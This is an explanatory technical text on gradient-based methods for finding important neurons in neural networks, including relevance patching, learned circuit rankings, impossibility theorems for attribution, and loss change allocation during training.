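Suppose the gap is 4.5 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.1, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.9, the circuit's completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The completeness test detects whether another group of neurons could do the same job. If one could, the circuit might have a faithfulness of 1, but the model would still choose the right verb without it.

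### Where to read the neurons

An MLP block ends with the *down-projection*, a matrix that turns the 14,336 activations into the shorter vector that the block adds to the model's running total. Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of this output vector as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection and found circuits about 100 times smaller, with similar faithfulness and circuit completeness. They found a similar difference in two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights.

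A likely explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, while the down-projection mixes the activations together to produce the output coordinates. The activations' scores were also more spread out, with more extreme values, so it took fewer neurons to reach the same total effect. The top-scoring activations came from many layers, while the top-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

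These first circuits, which used integrated gradients, were still somewhat larger than circuits made from the features of *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero on any one input. A different gradient score removed this difference in size.

### RelP step by step

The score is *relevance patching* (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues and Arora and colleagues developed around the same time. It changes the backward pass so that the result is no longer the true gradient. The model runs forward as usual. During the backward pass, the software then treats some factors as constants, fixed at the values they had on this input:

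| Operation | Ordinary calculation | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divides each value by the root mean square of the whole vector | The divisor |
| SiLU, the nonlinear function | $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, with $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ | $\sigma(x)$ |
| Attention | Adds up values from several positions, each with its own weight | The weights |

Freezing removes one source of the false zeros that affect ordinary gradients. SiLU, for example, has its minimum near $x=-1.28$, where its slope is zero, so the ordinary gradient times the input is zero even though the function's output is −0.28. With $\sigma(x)$ frozen at 0.22, the slope becomes 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the actual output, −0.28.

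RelP next corrects how credit passes back through products. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, the SiLU of one weighted sum and a second weighted sum. Suppose they are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. The gradient is 2 with respect to the first number and 3 with respect to the second, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a credit of 6. The total is 12, twice the activation. RelP's *half rule* halves the gradient through each product, so each number receives 3 and the total is correct. Without this rule, credit would double each time it passed back through such a block.

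Finally, the engineer multiplies the modified gradient by the difference between the neuron's activation on the original sentence and on its partner:

$$\text{RelP}_v=(v-v')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}.$$

If there is no partner sentence, $v'$ is zero. Arora and colleagues show that with the half rule, RelP has the completeness property of integrated gradients without averaging along a path. It needs one backward pass per input, compared with the ten they used for integrated gradients. However, no gradient flows back through the frozen attention weights, so RelP does not count a neuron's effect on which words a later attention block draws on, even when that is the only reason the neuron matters.

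With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when no partner sentences were available. The chosen neurons made sense in the template that includes "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, the top neurons were mostly in middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. At the last word before the verb, they were in very late layers and tracked the form of the coming verb.

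The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 top neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. The test sentences came from the same templates as the training sentences, so the agreement result is weak evidence of how well the same 200 neurons would do on ordinary text.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, 50 questions that require linking two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

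This time they started the backward pass from the sum of the five highest output scores and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that total. They removed 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Starting from a sum may partly explain why these neurons appeared so widely, since neurons that raise every answer's score also contribute to the sum.

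For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found the same groups in another model, using learned features instead of neurons.

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by *steering* them, which means multiplying each group's activations by a number, here chosen for each group from between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state, five of the six in all. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. These results support the labels, but they are weaker evidence about what the neurons do in normal operation, because large negative multipliers can push activations far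 outside their usual range.

Arora and colleagues got more convincing evidence on this point by testing a single neuron. They took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, a layer-23 neuron, and multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. On most of the 50 questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The gradient score therefore led to a neuron that drives the second step of the reasoning on many questions, not just the one about Dallas.

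The researchers also tested addition, using 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron's scores distinguished problems with answers ending in that digit from the rest with an accuracy of 0.9 or better, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### A shared benchmark

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks. It covers 12 task–model combinations, using four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include supplying the right person's name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks components, and the benchmark replaces the activations of components outside the resulting circuit with those from a partner input. The components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them, so a good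 result does not guarantee that a method can rank single neurons.

One of MIB's two summary measures is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, where lower is better. On the Llama tasks, Arora and colleagues report 0.08 for RelP, 0.10 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients and 0.74 for a random order. Plain attribution patching also scored 0.08, although they call RelP the best method on the benchmark. RelP's clear advantage for single neurons nearly disappears on these larger components.

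The other measure is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. A learned ranking has recently scored far higher on this measure than other methods.

### Matryoshka Attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking instead of calculating it from a fixed formula. Training adjusts only one score for each component and leaves the language model unchanged. The paper has the same lead author as the agreement study but a different team.

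All scores start at zero. At each step, the method draws a random circuit size $k$ and an input with its partner. It turns the scores $s_i$ into mask values between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c),$$

where it chooses the constant $c$ so that the mask values add up to $k$. The model then runs with each component at a mixture of two values:

$$h_i=\alpha_i a_i+(1-\alpha_i)a_i'.$$

$a_i$ is the component's activation in this run, and $a_i'$ is its activation on the partner input. A mask of 1 keeps $a_i$ unchanged, and a mask of 0 replaces it with $a_i'$. The loss is low when the model still gives the answer to the original input. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss at every score, which the optimizer uses to adjust the scores. Because $k$ keeps changing, the same scores have to work for small and large circuits. Raising $k$ raises every mask value, so each smaller circuit is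 contained in the larger ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls.

The first step is closely related to the gradient scores above. The derivative of $h_i$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $a_i-a_i'$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\,(a_i-a_i').$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to a component's mask value is gradient times activation difference. To get the derivative with respect to the component's score, the method multiplies this by the slope of $\sigma$ and subtracts an average over all components, because the mask values must still add up to $k$. All scores are equal at the start, so the slope and the average are the same for every component and don't affect the order. The first update therefore ranks components by gradient times activation difference, with the sign reversed because training lowers the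 loss.

The model runs on mixed activations rather than the original input. If the circuit can hold a tenth of the components, every mask value starts at 0.1. Averaged over all circuit sizes, the first update is a version of integrated gradients that gives the most weight to the middle of the path. After that, the mask values differ between components. The method then measures each component's gradient while partly replacing others, so the scores can reflect how components depend on one another.

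For single neurons, the results depended on the optimizer. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each update by the size of the gradient. With its usual settings, this can remove nearly all information except the gradient's sign, so a neuron with a tiny effect may move as far as one with a large effect. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that Adam did worse than plain gradient descent on neurons until they raised one of its constants from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$.

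### What a score of 5.6 means

Arora, Acharya and colleagues report an average area of 5.6 for their ranking of connections on MIB's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method came first on every combination of model and task, by margins of 45.9% to 343%.

A circuit that matched the original model at every size would have an area of about 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits typically favour the correct answer several times as strongly as the intact model does. They do this by leaving out components that work against the correct answer. Those components also drive the decision, but a ranking that maximizes the score difference puts them at the bottom.

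Arora, Acharya and colleagues criticize the measure themselves. A difference of scores has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, because those with at least half of the components account for half of the total width, while those with up to 1% account for less than a hundredth. A random order scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit contains everything.

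They therefore propose *compactness*, which measures how often the circuit scores the correct answer above the alternative, using a logarithmic scale of circuit size so that small circuits count much more. Their method did better than integrated gradients on some component types and slightly worse on others. Sampling small circuit sizes more often during training put their method ahead but reduced its area. For an engineer who wants a short list of neurons to test, the difference between the two methods is probably much smaller than it appears on the leaderboard.

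In the same comparison, the weak gradient methods' rankings of attention heads largely agreed with the learned ranking, but their rankings of MLP blocks did not. Since the neurons are in the MLP blocks, this counts against using plain gradients to find them.

### The impossibility result

Benchmarks show how methods do on particular tasks, while *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what can be concluded from a score in general. Its result covers methods that satisfy both completeness, in the integrated-gradients sense, and *linearity*. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties.

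Integrated gradients can give a neuron the same score in two networks where a small change in its activation has opposite effects. For example, a neuron might have a baseline of 0 and an activation of 2. In one network, the output is half the activation, so it rises from 0 to 1. In the other, the output rises from 0 to 2 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 as the activation reaches 2. Integrated gradients give the neuron a score of 1 in both networks because the output ends up 1 higher than it started. But at an activation of 2, the ordinary gradient is 0.5 in the first network and −1 in the second, so raising the activation slightly would raise the first network's output and lower the second's.

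Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is not rare. For any two kinds of behaviour near the current input, a sufficiently rich class of models, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size, contains two models that behave in these different ways but receive the same scores. So no rule for inferring a model's behaviour from its scores can do better than random guessing across the whole class. Their theorem covers scores for inputs, but it should also apply to scores for the neurons of one layer, because the layers above form a network that takes those neurons' activations as inputs.

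The theorem's importance depends on what the engineer wants to know. It concerns changes near the current value, such as whether a slightly higher activation would help. It does not rule out predicting what happens when a neuron returns to its baseline. In the example, both outputs fall by 1, as the score predicts. The theorem is also a worst-case result over many possible networks, and the scores could work better on trained language models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which for neurons means intervening on them.

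Arora, Acharya and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to their method, which is neither complete nor linear. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the masks nor the ranking, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. With only one component, the mask value would always equal $k$ and the score would stay at zero. They also argue that their method follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice because it directly optimizes the task the researcher chooses. This second argument is better, because the theorem not applying only means that the method could work. The evidence that it does work comes from the benchmarks.

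*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups. This would favour scoring neurons in groups that act together, though the proof is about input features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that gradients and integrated gradients assign importance to variables with no statistical link to the target. This objection matters less here, because a neuron can drive the output without correlating with the target.

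### Small changes and large ones

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) repeat the common objection that a gradient is a local measurement, while people usually want to know what happens when they remove a feature or change it a lot. They add that ordinary training does not favor models that are roughly linear over such a change, and that users may be unable to tell whether a model is.

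They argue this for input words, but curvature causes the same problem for neurons. They do not measure the size of the error. They work at Guide Labs, which builds a language model designed to be interpretable, as an alternative to analysing ordinary models after training.

The last part of the argument is weaker for neurons, because an engineer with access to the model can ablate the top candidates and compare the results with the scores. The agreement study was a severe test of this kind. It made a large change, setting hundreds of thousands of neurons to their averages at once, and keeping the 200 with the highest RelP scores still preserved nearly all of the behaviour. But RelP is not a true local gradient, so its success does not show that ordinary gradients predict the effects of large changes well.

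### Neurons or learned features

Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right units to score. The main argument for sparse autoencoders is that a model may spread a feature over many neurons, which is called superposition, and a single learned feature may capture it. Another common argument is that circuits made of neurons have to be much larger than circuits made of learned features. The agreement study weakens this second argument, because part of the apparent difference in size came from comparing learned features with MLP outputs instead of activations.

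Arora and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders reproduce the activations imperfectly, leaving an error term that no one can interpret. In their comparison, this error term could itself be a component of a circuit. Learned features can also mix several meanings, and researchers who want to follow a model through training have to train new autoencoders. Madsen and colleagues add that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. They cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

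Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and individual neurons can be hard to interpret too. For example, the highest-scoring neuron just before the verb in "The secretaries near the cars" has a positive activation on the English word "it" and a negative one on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Its automatic description mentions "it" and "may", and few people would guess from that that the neuron helps choose between "has" and "have".

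## Recording gradients throughout training

Gradient scores such as RelP describe a trained network. An engineer with access to the training run can also record gradients while the network learns, to see when each neuron or weight changed and whether the change lowered the loss.

For a given input, the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's *activation* shows whether a higher activation would reduce the loss. A negative gradient means that it would. The gradient with respect to a *weight* shows which way the weight should move. Training changes only the weights, so an activation can move in the direction its gradient indicates only if the weights below it can produce that change.

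The chain rule connects the two gradients. For a neuron with activation $a$ and weighted sum $z$, and a weight $w$ on an incoming value $x$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=x\,\sigma'(z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

The weight's gradient is an average of this product over many inputs, so positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose the neuron is active on two images, both with $x=1$, and the gradients at its activation are −0.3 and +0.3. The average gradient at the weight is 0, although a higher activation would reduce the loss on the first image and a lower one would reduce it on the second. A record of weight gradients alone would not show this conflict.

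### Which way each image pushes a neuron

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, recorded activation gradients in a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. They trained three versions of it on MNIST for 50 passes through the data, one with ReLU, one with the sigmoid function and one with no nonlinear function. After every 10 batches, they calculated the gradient of the loss at randomly chosen neurons for 30,000 images, which came to 2,350 readings.

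For each pair of image and neuron, they kept only the sign of the gradient and averaged it over the readings. An average of −1 means a higher activation would have lowered the loss at every reading, and +1 means it would have raised the loss at every reading. If the sign was positive about as often as negative, the average is near 0.

Most averages were +1 or −1, with about half of the images on each side. Training therefore pushed each neuron consistently upward on one half of the images and downward on the other, much as if the neuron were learning to sort the images into two groups. The paper shows three neurons, one from the second layer of each version. In all three, the two groups' weighted sums moved apart during training but still overlapped at the end.

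The paper shows averages for only six neurons, one from each hidden layer of each version, and describes its evidence as preliminary. The research group's web page, *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training* (ISPGroup), states that the sign is always the same for a given image, but the paper found this only for most images. The averages also leave out gradients of exactly zero, which appeared when the network was so confident that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Because every sign counts equally, a tiny gradient late in training affects the average as much as a large one at the start.

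For the layer just before the output scores, there is a simple reason to expect constant signs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, if $w_k$ is the weight from the neuron to the score for digit $k$, $p_k$ is that digit's probability and $c$ is the correct digit, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\sum_k p_k w_k-w_c.$$

The gradient is negative when the neuron's weight to the correct digit is above the probability-weighted average of its weights to all the digits. If the neuron starts with an unusually high weight to "7", images of "7" will push its activation up as long as that weight stays above the average. With random starting weights, the neuron's weights to about half of the digits should be above the average. The two groups could then be two sets of digits, though Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer don't report which digits were in each group.

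The same pattern appeared in the version without a nonlinear function, where the choice of neurons is largely arbitrary. The constant signs are therefore weak evidence that individual neurons are natural units of learning.

The ReLU version gives better evidence for this. Images for which a ReLU neuron outputs zero have no direct effect on what it learns. At the end of training, the ReLU neuron that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer examined separated its two groups much more accurately among images with a positive weighted sum than among the rest. They suggest that each neuron specializes in some of the images and that neighbouring neurons handle the others.

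Which neuron learns a given function may depend partly on luck. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (2026) analyses individual neurons in networks with a single hidden ReLU layer and concludes that favourable starting conditions give some neurons larger final weights than others. Different neurons could therefore learn the same function in two training runs, in which case an engineer could not reuse a list of neurons from an earlier run.

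Gradients may also keep a constant sign less often in networks that learn in stages. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict that one training example's influence on another can change sign during training, with sharp peaks when the network moves from one stage to the next. Their prediction concerns pairs of examples rather than neurons, but it is a reason to keep the separate readings as well as their average.

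### Dividing the loss change among the weights

The sign of a gradient shows which direction of change in a weight would reduce the loss, but not whether the weight moved that way. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with *loss change allocation*, which multiplies the gradient at each weight by the weight's actual movement.

The method starts from a standard result in calculus: the change in a function between two points equals the integral of its gradient along any path between them. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $L$ for the loss on the full training set. Over a training run of $T$ steps,

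$$L(\theta_T)-L(\theta_0)=\int \nabla L(\theta)\cdot d\theta .$$

The dot product is a sum with one term for each weight, so the integral splits in the same way. For the step from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the contribution of weight $i$ is approximately

$$A_{t,i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^{(i)}}\Big|_{\theta_t}\left(\theta^{(i)}_{t+1}-\theta^{(i)}_t\right).$$

Suppose the gradient at a weight is −0.2 and the optimizer raises the weight by 0.05. The weight's contribution is −0.2 × 0.05 = −0.01, so this movement lowered the loss by about 0.01. Lan and colleagues call a weight with a negative contribution *helping* and one with a positive contribution *hurting*. A weight that doesn't move contributes nothing, however steep its gradient. The contributions of all the weights add up to the change in the loss, and a neuron's share is the sum of the contributions of the weights leading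 into it.

The gradient must be computed on the full training set, although the optimizer uses a small batch at each step. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by minus the learning rate times the batch gradient. Multiplying that movement by the same batch gradient gives minus the learning rate times the square of that gradient, which is never positive, so every weight would appear to help at every step. Lan and colleagues note that an earlier measure based on batch gradients overestimated the contributions for the full training set.

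The formula also assumes that the gradient stays the same during the step. If it went from −0.2 at the start to 0 halfway and +0.2 at the end, the weight would have crossed a valley and ended up no lower than it began, but the formula would still give −0.01. Lan and colleagues correct for this by also calculating the gradient at the midpoint and the end:

$$\bar g=\tfrac16\left(g_{\text{start}}+4g_{\text{mid}}+g_{\text{end}}\right).$$

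In this example, the corrected gradient is 0 and so is the contribution. If the gradient had instead gone from −0.2 to −0.1 to 0, the average would be −0.1 and the contribution −0.005. When the error in a step was still too large, they divided the step into smaller ones.

For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 using gradient descent with momentum, the uncorrected contributions added up to almost 13 times the true fall in the loss. With the correction, the error in the total was below 0.3% for every network Lan and colleagues tested.

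### Half of the weights hurt at each step

Lan and colleagues applied the method to four networks, two on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. Of the weights that had an effect, only 50 to 58% helped at an average step. The highest figure was for a small three-layer MNIST network, and both CIFAR-10 networks were between 50 and 51%. No group of weights helped consistently, and most weights helped in about half the steps and hurt in the rest.

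Part of the reason is that weights overshoot. The optimizer used momentum, which carries over much of the previous movement into the next step. A weight can therefore pass the bottom of a valley in the loss and climb the other side before turning back. In ResNet-20, the average weight changed direction once every 6.7 steps. Its movement reduced the loss on the way down and increased it on the way up, and the net effect was much smaller than the individual contributions.

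The contributions were also *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a bell curve, and these extremes contributed about three times as much as they would have in one. A ranking from a single step will therefore consist mostly of weights that happened to be in the middle of a large swing, many of which will swing back a few steps later. It makes more sense to rank weights or neurons by their total contribution over a longer period.

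Lan and colleagues also calculated the contributions separately for each digit. In the three-layer MNIST network, one neuron in the first layer mostly helped with "0" and another mostly helped with "0" and "8". When they arranged the contributions of a neuron's 784 incoming weights as an image, it gave some idea of what the neuron was learning, while an image of the weights themselves showed no clear pattern.

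### Layers that raise the loss

Adding up the contributions by layer showed that, in ResNet-20 trained without Adam, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training, while every layer in between lowered it. The result was consistent across ten runs, so it is unlikely to be noise.

Lan and colleagues tried freezing those layers. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped it from raising the loss, but its neighbours then lowered the loss less, and the final loss did not improve. Freezing the last layer did improve the final loss on both training and test images, because the gain from freezing it outweighed the smaller contributions from the other layers. Training the last layer at a tenth of the normal learning rate had a similar effect.

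They suspected that the last layer was reacting too late. With their usual momentum of 0.9, each update uses information that is nine steps old on average. When they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, that layer went from hurting to helping, almost in proportion to the reduction, but the neighbouring layers began to hurt. A layer's total therefore depends on how quickly it learns relative to the others, so it isn't a fixed property of the layer.

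Training a layer can improve the final loss even when the layer's total is positive. The last layer of AllCNN, another CIFAR-10 network, also hurt overall, but freezing it made the final loss worse. In the two main MNIST networks, every layer helped.

### Larger models and other directions

Lan and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, and asked whether a sample of the training data could replace the full set. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, tried this on a transformer that translates between English and German. They replaced the full dataset with a new batch at each update, which made training take only about twice as long. On 10,000 sentences, few enough for the full calculation, the batch and full-data calculations ranked the parts of the network in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.905.

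In the decoder, which writes the translation, higher layers contributed more to the fall in the loss than lower ones. The word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, contributed very little, mostly through frequent words. However, Zhu and colleagues divided each group's total by its number of weights, which lowers the score of a large group in which only a few weights change at each update. They also used the formula without the midpoint correction. Their rank comparison tests the sampling but doesn't rule out the large errors that Lan and colleagues found with that formula.

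Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, changed the method more substantially. Their version, *POLCA*, divides the change in loss on each example separately, and divides it among directions that combine many weights instead of among single weights. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ of length 1, the contribution of a step is

$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)+\text{a curvature term}.$$

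How loss change allocation divides a change in loss depends on the directions used to describe the weights' movement. Suppose two weights have gradients of −0.2 and −0.1 and both move by +0.05. Loss change allocation gives them −0.01 and −0.005. If one direction instead represents both weights rising together and another represents one rising while the other falls, the first direction receives the whole −0.015, because both weights moved by the same amount.

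At different points in training, Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss on the training data curved most sharply. They removed directions that didn't lower the loss overall, since these probably reflected oscillation. For each remaining direction, they added up each example's contributions over time and grouped examples whose totals rose and fell together.

They first tested this on a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers, to see whether the groups would separate digits that require a carry from those that don't. The best group from ordinary loss curves was 51% carries. Single-weight contributions raised this to 79%, and POLCA to 97%. POLCA without the curvature term reached 95%, so most of the improvement came from the directions.

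The comparison with single weights may overstate POLCA's advantage, because Kangaslahti and colleagues followed only the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training, and others might have done better. Random directions also produced a group that was 90% carries, but they were poor at detecting sudden changes after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. Such changes appeared in 36% of POLCA's groups, 3% of those from random directions and 2% of those from single weights.

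In a second model, with 40 million weights and trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that separating the directions can also show where in the weights a skill develops. But each direction can include weights from the whole network, and the researchers don't identify neurons or test them by ablation.

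*Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026), a study of one type of language model, uses the same calculation but replaces the loss with any measured quantity that varies smoothly enough with the weights. It divides the change in that quantity among layers, modules or parts of the optimizer's update. In principle, an engineer could divide the change in the score for "7" on a single image this way, and that score is closer to a decision than the average loss is.

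*LIRA* (2026) adjusts each layer's capacity while a language model is fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. At regular intervals, LIRA roughly estimates how much recent changes to each layer have affected the loss, and gives layers with a larger effect more capacity in the next interval. It uses only the size of the effect, not its direction, so a layer whose changes increased the loss can also receive more capacity.

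### How much to store

The full record takes a lot of computation and storage. With the midpoint correction, each training step needs two gradients over the entire training set, one at the midpoint and one at the end. The end gradient is reused as the starting gradient for the next step. For ResNet-20, Lan and colleagues needed 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or more than a day for 5,000 steps. They used four processors to shorten the wait.

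The network has only 273,066 weights, so storage is manageable. The figure for the full record below comes from Lan and colleagues' 1.2 megabytes per step, and the other two assume four bytes per weight:

| Record of ResNet-20 over 5,000 steps | Storage | Full-data gradients during training |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight's contribution at every step | 6 GB | Two per step |
| One running total for each weight | 1.1 MB | Two per step |
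| A copy of the weights every 200 steps | About 28 MB | None |

For a language model with eight billion weights, one step of the full record would take up 32 gigabytes, and a training run of 100,000 steps would produce about 3.2 million gigabytes. Keeping only a running total solves the storage problem but doesn't speed up the calculation, and after training the engineer can't tell when the learning took place.

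Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, are more flexible because the engineer can decide later which gradients to calculate. Many training runs save them anyway. But they don't record the path the weights took between copies. When weights change direction every six or seven steps, checkpoints 200 steps apart miss most of the movement. The engineer can still integrate the gradient along a straight line between two checkpoints and get contributions that add up to the correct total, but how that total divides among the weights depends on the path, just as the conductance of two neurons depends on which one rises first. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* similarly notes that its formula is exact for the two endpoints but doesn't imply that training followed the line between them.

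Kangaslahti and colleagues took readings as often as their computing resources allowed. For the addition model, the interval between POLCA readings is 20 steps in the paper's text but 5 in its list of settings. For the larger Wikipedia model, the interval was 200 steps. They expect that they would have to use fewer checkpoints for larger models, which would make the groups harder to detect. Finding the directions of sharpest curvature would also take too much computation, although their results suggest that directions that are easier to compute might be good enough.

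Summaries need the least storage, but the engineer has to choose them before training. Zhu and colleagues saved one average per part of the network for every 15 updates. This removes much of the back-and-forth movement, but single neurons can't be looked up later. In models with 14 to 472 million weights, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reduces each step to three numbers: the size of the update, the size of the gradient and how closely their directions align. Their product approximates the change in the loss, but does not show where in the network the change came from.

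Activation gradients are easier to summarize. Saving the sign of every gradient for all 1,024 hidden neurons in Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's network would produce about 72 billion values. Keeping one running average for each image and neuron would reduce this to 31 million. Keeping separate averages for several stages of training would take only a few times as much space and would still show a lasting change of sign.

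An engineer looking for neurons to test can reasonably compromise by saving ordinary checkpoints and a running total for each neuron, with gradients from freshly drawn batches. If something interesting happens between two checkpoints, the engineer can rerun that part of training and record every step, provided they also saved the data order and random settings.

### Where learning happened and where the decision is made

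Even a perfect record of training would not identify the neurons behind a given decision. For example, the weights in the frozen last layer of ResNet-20 never changed, so loss change allocation gives the layer exactly zero. Yet every output score is computed with those random weights, and setting the layer's output to zero would make all the scores equal. The other layers had learned to produce values that the random weights turned into correct answers.

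The first layer of the normally trained ResNet-20 is another example. Its total contribution was positive, meaning that the changes to its weights raised the loss overall, but the finished network receives all its information about the image through that layer. The total measures the effect of those changes during training, while ablation compares the finished network with and without the layer.

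A weight can also receive credit for something the finished network no longer uses. Suppose a connection's weight rises from 0 to 1 early in training and lowers the loss by 0.5. Later, another neuron takes over the same function, and the weight drifts back to 0 without affecting the loss. Its total contribution is still −0.5, although the connection now passes no signal. Recording contributions separately for each stage of training would show when the weight was useful, but the engineer would have to examine the finished network to learn that it no longer is.

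A whole layer of a real network may change during training in ways that make little difference to the finished network. Lan and colleagues cite work by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer, who found that resetting some layers of a trained network to their starting values did not harm its performance.

Loss change allocation normally uses the average loss over the training set, whereas an engineer may want to explain why the network called one particular image a "7". Using the loss on that image, or the difference between two of its scores, makes the record more relevant. But the record still divides up only how the score changed since the start of training, so it leaves out whatever the random starting weights already contributed.

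Training records are better suited to questions about training itself, such as when the network learned to carry digits or which layers might be worth freezing. Lan and colleagues also propose comparing contributions on training and validation data, since a weight that lowers the loss only on the training data is probably overfitting. For a decision the finished network makes, a neuron with a large total is a candidate for ablation, but one with a total near zero may still be essential.

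## Tracing a neuron's training updates back to the examples that caused them

Loss change allocation can show that changes to a neuron's weights lowered the loss, but not which training examples caused those changes. To find out, an engineer has to divide each update among the examples in the batch. If the examples behind a neuron's largest changes share a word or a topic, that suggests what the neuron does in the finished network, which the engineer can test by ablating the neuron.

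In 2023, researchers in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried this on a small language model. Their post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, gives enough detail to check how well the results support the method.

### Recording every update

The model was a transformer with three layers and 12.2 million weights. The researchers cut WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into passages of 35 words and trained the model on them in batches of 20. They went through the data five times, so the model processed about 292,000 passages, counting repeats.

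They first compared each batch's update with all the text in that batch and found no discernible relationship. They then calculated the gradient for each passage separately. In plain gradient descent, a batch's update is the sum of the updates from its passages. Leaving aside a cap that the researchers put on the size of the gradient, passage $j$ in a batch of $n$ moves a weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w_j=-\frac{\alpha}{n}\,\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial w},$$

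where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $L_j$ is the loss on that passage. Opposite pushes that cancel in the batch's update therefore both appear in the record.

The record took up 882 GB, or four bytes for each of about 755,000 weights on each of the 292,000 passages. It covers only about 6% of the model's weights because the researchers left out the tables that convert words into vectors and vectors back into word scores. These tables hold most of the weights in such a small model.

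### From weight changes to words

At each training step, the researchers kept only the 1,000 largest weight changes, about 0.13% of those recorded. For each weight, they collected the passages that caused its large changes and looked for words that were unusually common in them.

Simple rankings did not work. Ranking words by how much more common they were in a weight's passages than in the full training data favoured rare strings such as "gy", which appeared three times in one weight's passages. Ranking them by number of appearances favoured "the" and the comma. The researchers tried several statistical measures before settling on a rule with three thresholds. They kept the words that appeared at least 20 times, took the 100 of those with the highest relative frequency, and then chose the three with the most appearances.

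For one weight in the third layer, the rule picked out words such as "slam", "finals" and "federer", which were six to ten times as common as in the full data. This looks like a sports topic, though a few tennis articles could have produced the same list. The researchers also chose the thresholds by hand after other methods gave implausible words, so a plausible list is weak evidence that the method works.

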